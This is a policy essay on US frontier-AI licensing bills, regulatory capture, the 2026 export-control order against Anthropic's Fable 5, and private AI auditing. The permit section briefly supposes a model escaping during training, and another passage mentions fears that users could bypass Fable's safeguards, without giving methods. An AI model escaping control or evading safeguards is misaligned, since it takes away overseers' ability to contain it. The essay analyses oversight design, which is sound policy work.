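| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
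| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | Can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive; developers liable to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see far more than an official who reads applications, but people who work beside a company's engineers for years can come to share their outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant for this reason. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide much of what counts as dangerous.

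Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body funded by the industry. The body would not have to fight for money in Congress each year, but companies could gain the kind of leverage over it that drug makers have over the FDA. That risk depends largely on whether companies can refuse to pay, because a large developer could much more easily threaten to withhold money from a voluntary fund. Congress made the fees compulsory for the board that inspects the auditors of public companies, and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission control over its budget.

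### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department already had power over AI models in June 2026, without any of these bills. On 12 June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a federal directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable that week as a limited version of Mythos, which it had kept from most users because of fears about cyberattacks.

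In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) reported the government's side for Politico. Anthropic had assured officials that Fable was safe. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users might bypass its safeguards. Senior officials tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and imposed the controls when that failed. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that one official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses.

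Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify the security concerns. It accepted that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Marcus, as noted above, thought officials had panicked over a flaw that nearly every language model has. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

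Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a request from the administration, so it would be too simple to treat this as one company using the government against a rival. The government also had a case for acting quickly, because a licensing hearing lasting months would have been useless if criminals could have used Fable for serious attacks.

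The episode does show a danger other than capture by companies or the safety movement. A president's officials can take a model off the market within a day without having to publish their reasons. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review. An elected president is accountable in a way that a captured regulator is not, but could still use this power to punish a company that had offended the White House or spare one that had pleased it. Blumenthal and Hawley had also recommended export controls on advanced models, but their targets were China, Russia and other adversaries, not foreign nationals in general.

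A licensing law could allow an emergency suspension of a few days, after which officials would have to give their evidence to the developer and defend it before a judge. It would also have to prevent the president from using export controls to avoid that process, because otherwise the White House would hold the power despite the new body's procedures.

### What "independent" can still mean

In American law, an independent agency is usually one whose heads the president can't dismiss over a disagreement about policy. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but in *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Court would almost certainly also reject it for the single commissioner Marcus suggested to lead a licensing agency.

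Anyone designing an AI commission should assume that the president could dismiss its members, although commissions with several members once looked safer from dismissal. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump's dismissals of members of two such bodies stand while their lawsuits continued, and that December it heard arguments on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. An AI commission would write rules, grant licences and punish violations, so it would be unlikely to qualify for any exception to this power. The question doesn't arise for the Commerce and Energy Departments, because the president can already dismiss their secretaries.

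Congress can still give an AI regulator some independence in how it works. It can require the regulator to publish its criteria and give written reasons for its decisions, protect career technical staff, and fund the regulator outside annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld such funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would also keep their powers if a president replaced the regulator's leaders, and could still act against a dangerous product that a compliant regulator had approved. They could do little for a developer whose model the president had wrongly ordered off the market. That developer would need a court with the authority to review the order quickly.

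## The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act: permits and limits on who may serve

Blumenthal and Hawley dealt with conflicts of interest in one sentence, while the Center for AI Policy wrote a whole bill, with rules on who could run an AI agency, how it would decide on permits and when a court could overrule it. The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had never worked in politics. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the Center said it wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI" and would talk openly to policymakers about extinction. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases, was its legislative director and later ran it.

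The Center posted the bill in March 2024 and announced it as model legislation on 9 April, in a *Release* (2024). No member of Congress introduced it, although the web article *The Dawn of Regulation* reports that Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters led it in the Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause that April in *RTFB*. He writes a newsletter on AI and supports regulating frontier models, but he disliked several parts of the bill.

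### Four tiers and four permits

On Mowshowitz's reading, the bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its Administrator, with Senate confirmation. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

| Tier | Initial test | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
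| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP | Register the training plan in advance and test the model every month |
| High | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The second tier starts at a hundredth of the computing threshold in Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill. Mowshowitz thought this starting point was too low. A developer in the third tier would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights and deployment. It would have to reapply after any substantial change to the hardware, the model or the group of users. Makers of specialised systems, such as fraud detectors, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

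### One model's path through the agency

Suppose a company is training a medium-concern model. It has registered its plan and tests the model each month. In the fourth month, the model scores 80 per cent on one of the benchmarks listed in the Act. It then counts as high-concern, so the company must stop training and report the result.

A company that wanted to avoid this could have lobbied earlier over which benchmarks went on the list. It could also cheat by training the model to score 79, because it runs the monthly tests itself. The bill protects whistleblowers and makes it a crime to sabotage a score on purpose. But the offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail, and Mowshowitz thought it had to be a felony.

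The company then applies for a training permit. Officials score its plans for insuring against harm, detecting incidents, predicting the model's capabilities and stopping it from escaping during training. A company with good lawyers can make a thin plan look thorough. Knowingly making false statements is a felony, which should deter companies from fabricating claims but not from submitting overly optimistic ones.

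Three of the agency's "AI judges", who are human officials, decide each permit application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They can grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for changes. Because the agency picks the three at random, a company can't cultivate the ones who will hear its case. It could still lobby the Administrator, who appoints all the judges, or offer work to the evaluators. The bill also allows for the agency being too short of staff to meet the deadline, and a large developer with other products to sell can wait more easily than a start-up.

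If the judges refuse a permit, the company can go to an appeals board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. The board has fixed members, so it lacks the protection of random selection. Mowshowitz thought the structure was backwards because the worst mistake here is to let a dangerous model through, whereas criminal courts give defendants several chances because their worst mistake is to convict an innocent person.

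The bill does create a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who could contest decisions that were too lenient. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, welcomed this but warned that confidentiality rules might hinder the deputy. The deputy works inside the agency, so a president who wanted lenient decisions could look for a deputy who wouldn't object to them. An outside group with the same right of appeal would be harder to silence.

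### Who may work there

Senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. For three years after leaving they could not lobby, and they could accept only "reasonable compensation". The agency could hire faster than most of the government and pay 150 per cent of the usual base salary for many posts.

The rule for people leaving office is weaker than it looks. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board soon after he stepped down as FDA commissioner, and an equivalent rule would apparently have allowed this, provided that his pay was reasonable and he did not lobby. The Act is stricter about people arriving, and Mowshowitz worried that it was too harsh. Anyone from an AI lab who took office in April 2024 would have had to leave the lab by April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Higher pay would help with recruitment, but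 one and a half times a government salary is still far less than a frontier lab pays a senior researcher.

In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson noted another provision, under which prosecutors could charge agency employees who "willfully and intentionally" refused to perform their duties under the act. He listed it among the bill's criminal penalties. It would also deter an official from ignoring a violation as a favour to a company, but it might equally frighten one who honestly thought a rule too strict.

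Chilson also objected that the agency would fund itself through fines and fees, which would tempt it to impose more of them and weaken Congress's control of its budget. The AI Now Institute had the opposite worry about the FDA, that dependence on industry fees makes a regulator too accommodating. The effect would depend on whether the agency raised more money from fines, which would encourage it to be severe, or from application fees, which would encourage it to keep applicants coming.

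These rules don't fix a flaw in the permit criteria, under which judges would score an applicant partly on its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Established developers have earned a reputation by releasing models, which a newcomer can't do without a permit. So even an honest judge who had never owned shares in an AI company would favour the companies already in the market. Mowshowitz feared that favoured insiders would get permits easily while newcomers, or someone the government disliked, such as Elon Musk, would not.

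Mowshowitz understood why the Center wanted this discretion. Companies can game fixed rules, and an official who cannot consider whether a lab is acting in bad faith needs much harsher rules to provide the same protection. Still, he would have turned more of the scoring factors into plain requirements. That seems right for reputation in particular, since the agency could instead require insurance or a tested incident plan, which a new company can buy or build.

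The criteria would also favour companies that keep their models closed. The judges would consider whether a developer can trace how people use a model, monitor it and shut it down, and nobody can do these things once the weights are public. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. The bill requires officials to weigh the benefits of openness and forbids automatic refusals, but Mowshowitz, who thinks high-concern models should stay closed, did not see how an open one could pass.

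### "A government jobs program for doomers"

Chilson was by then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. In a social media post that Mowshowitz reproduced, he called the planned agency a democratically unaccountable "government jobs program for doomers". He pointed to the rule-making section, where the Center had tried to protect the agency from both Congress and the courts.

The bill would let the Administrator waive the 60-day delay that normally applies before a major federal rule takes effect, whenever waiting would leave a major security risk uncontained. The delay gives Congress time to reject a rule by joint resolution, which it could still do after a waiver. The president can already waive the delay in an emergency. The Congressional Review Act generally bars courts from reviewing determinations that officials make under it, so it is doubtful that a court could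 review the Administrator's finding of a risk, although Mowshowitz believed one could.

The next clause is much harder to defend. When Congress rejects a rule, an agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if one important threshold or penalty changed by at least 20 per cent. Suppose Congress rejected a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as too strict. The agency could lower it to 8 × 10^24, which is stricter still, and put the new rule into force at once. To block it, Congress would have to pass another resolution, which the president could veto. Mowshowitz conceded that Chilson had a strong point, called the clause "shenanigans" and wanted it deleted.

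The clause on court review applies only to rules that make a definition or a scoring criterion stricter. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the Administrator had exceeded his or her authority. Chilson described the bill as having a "one-way ratchet". The ratchet would hinder a company that had won over the agency and wanted a looser rule, but it would also preserve the first Administrator's view of the danger after voters had elected a president who disagreed.

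Mowshowitz had reservations about this clause too, but thought the two exceptions left room for a court to stop real excess. The exception for exceeding authority is narrow because the bill also directs courts to interpret the agency's powers broadly. A challenger relying on the other exception would have to prove that a risk is absent, which hardly anyone could do for a new frontier model. The agency would still be under some democratic control, since the Senate would confirm its head, the agency would report to Congress every year, and Congress could amend the law.

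Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the whole scheme an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint". Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, attacked a clause calling for judges to rewrite any unconstitutional part to reduce risk as far as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz defended that clause as a sensible way to preserve Congress's intent. He also showed the bill to an acquaintance with long experience in politics outside AI, who thought it was professionally drafted but made a serious mistake by not putting the work inside an existing agency, which would already have administrators and enforcement staff.

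The hiring rules give Chilson's phrase more support than the rule-making clauses do. Mowshowitz's summary of the conflict rules mentions no limit on ties to advocacy groups. If there was none, a member of the Center's staff could have joined the agency on the day it opened, while an engineer who had left OpenAI two years earlier could not. University and government scientists would also have been eligible, so the agency's staff need not have leaned heavily toward advocates. The three-year rule would have excluded even safety researchers who worked at the labs, but it would also have excluded many of the people best able to say that a feared capability did not work in practice.

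Robins, who would have been thrilled to see something like the bill pass, wrote that it "only works with aligned officials", meaning officials who take the danger seriously. Chilson agreed that the agency would need such people, but feared an agency full of them. The Center could have met Chilson's objection by applying a cooling-off period to senior staff of advocacy groups, or by requiring nominees to disclose grants from foundations with a position on AI risk. A quota for sceptics on each panel of judges would be harder to write, since someone would have to decide who counts as a sceptic.

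The Center replied to Chilson in July with *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024), which did not mention who would staff the agency or the 20 per cent clause. Green-Lowe wrote that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models. By Mowshowitz's account, the makers of such systems could use the short form, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Green-Lowe also called false Chilson's claim that open-source projects would have to verify and track their users, but he supported the denial only by noting that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. He was more precise about the emergency powers, which Chilson had said would let the Administrator alone shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe answered that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

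### Private auditors in the 2025 bill

A year later the Center published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced in April that the act would exempt any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. This exemption answers most of the complaint about small firms. Larger developers would need independent private auditors to certify their safeguards as adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before it issued a deployment permit.

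The change was partly political. Green-Lowe described the new version as "more Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for the bureaucracy. He also argued that outside evaluators have little bargaining power because no law requires developers to hire them, though some already do. Many get only a preview of the model and little time. If the government could block a release over an inadequate audit, an auditor could insist on seeing the real product.

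This solves the problem of a company refusing an audit, but the company could still shop for a friendly auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, objects that in similar schemes developers typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's AI law, argues that a developer has leverage over an assessor's findings if it can decide whether to hire the assessor again. The essay proposes that an independent body accredit assessors. Accreditation would keep out frauds and amateurs, but competent auditors would still have a reason to please the developers who might rehire them.

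Even an auditor with a strong reputation can depend on the company it examines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's agents after an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the one in the attack. The credits show how expensive an independent investigation can be, and an auditor without such help might have had to do less. They don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

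Supporters of private verifiers have a reasonable answer to the charge that this is self-regulation. In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield pointed out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. The comparison is apt, but companies do choose and pay their auditors, and Congress created the board that inspects those auditors only after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

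The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by getting it wrong. The Center's 2024 bill had already proposed letting the agency make insurance a condition of a permit. Insurers would have good reason to study accidents they could afford to cover. But they would have less reason to worry about the kind of harm the Center most wanted to prevent, a catastrophe that would bankrupt them whatever premium they had charged.

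In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed starting with government examiners, arguing that no healthy market in private verification existed. Private verifiers would join only in risk areas where the regulator had certified that enough qualified ones were available. Each developer would at first face the government and one verifier of its choice, and later two verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review.

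ARI would also pass all fees through a fund that the regulator controls, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that may come from one developer, rotate examiners, and restrict their movement to and from the companies they examine. The government would always carry out some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough. Verifiers would check only whether the developer was following the plan.

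By comparison, the Center's second bill shifts much of the pressure from the agency to the auditors, who are probably easier to influence because they need clients. It reduces capture only if the agency can repeat some of the auditors' work and catch those who are lenient. Green-Lowe wanted the agency to have special powers to recruit technical staff for this purpose. His bill would also let groups sue, but only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, so lawsuits would rarely expose a lax audit before a disaster.

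Private audits don't remove the risk of ideological capture either, since auditors would probably recruit from the same small circle of specialists as an agency would. Developers who choose their auditors can avoid those they consider alarmist, which screens out zealots but also anyone strict. ARI's pairing of a chosen verifier with an assigned one handles this better, because each would have to explain why the other reached a different conclusion.

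### The end of the Center

The Center called the second bill "relatively ambitious" but also presented it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. Within weeks, the Center was running out of money. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that it had ten staff and about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the centre of the reporting on congressional fellows, had since turned the Center down, as had several other funders concerned with AI safety. The Center soon shut down for lack of funding, and Kraus described it in *AI Policy Weekly #77* as "essentially closed for the foreseeable future".

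Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings between the Center and congressional offices. Three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, and he said such edits would protect, for example, the financial independence of safety officials. None of those bills passed. The funders' refusals count against the idea that a single network pays for whatever advances its doctrine, although funders may have thought other groups more effective. One reader who worked in government relations suggested, in a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, that press coverage tying safety groups to their donors, such as Politico's, might have made the donors wary.
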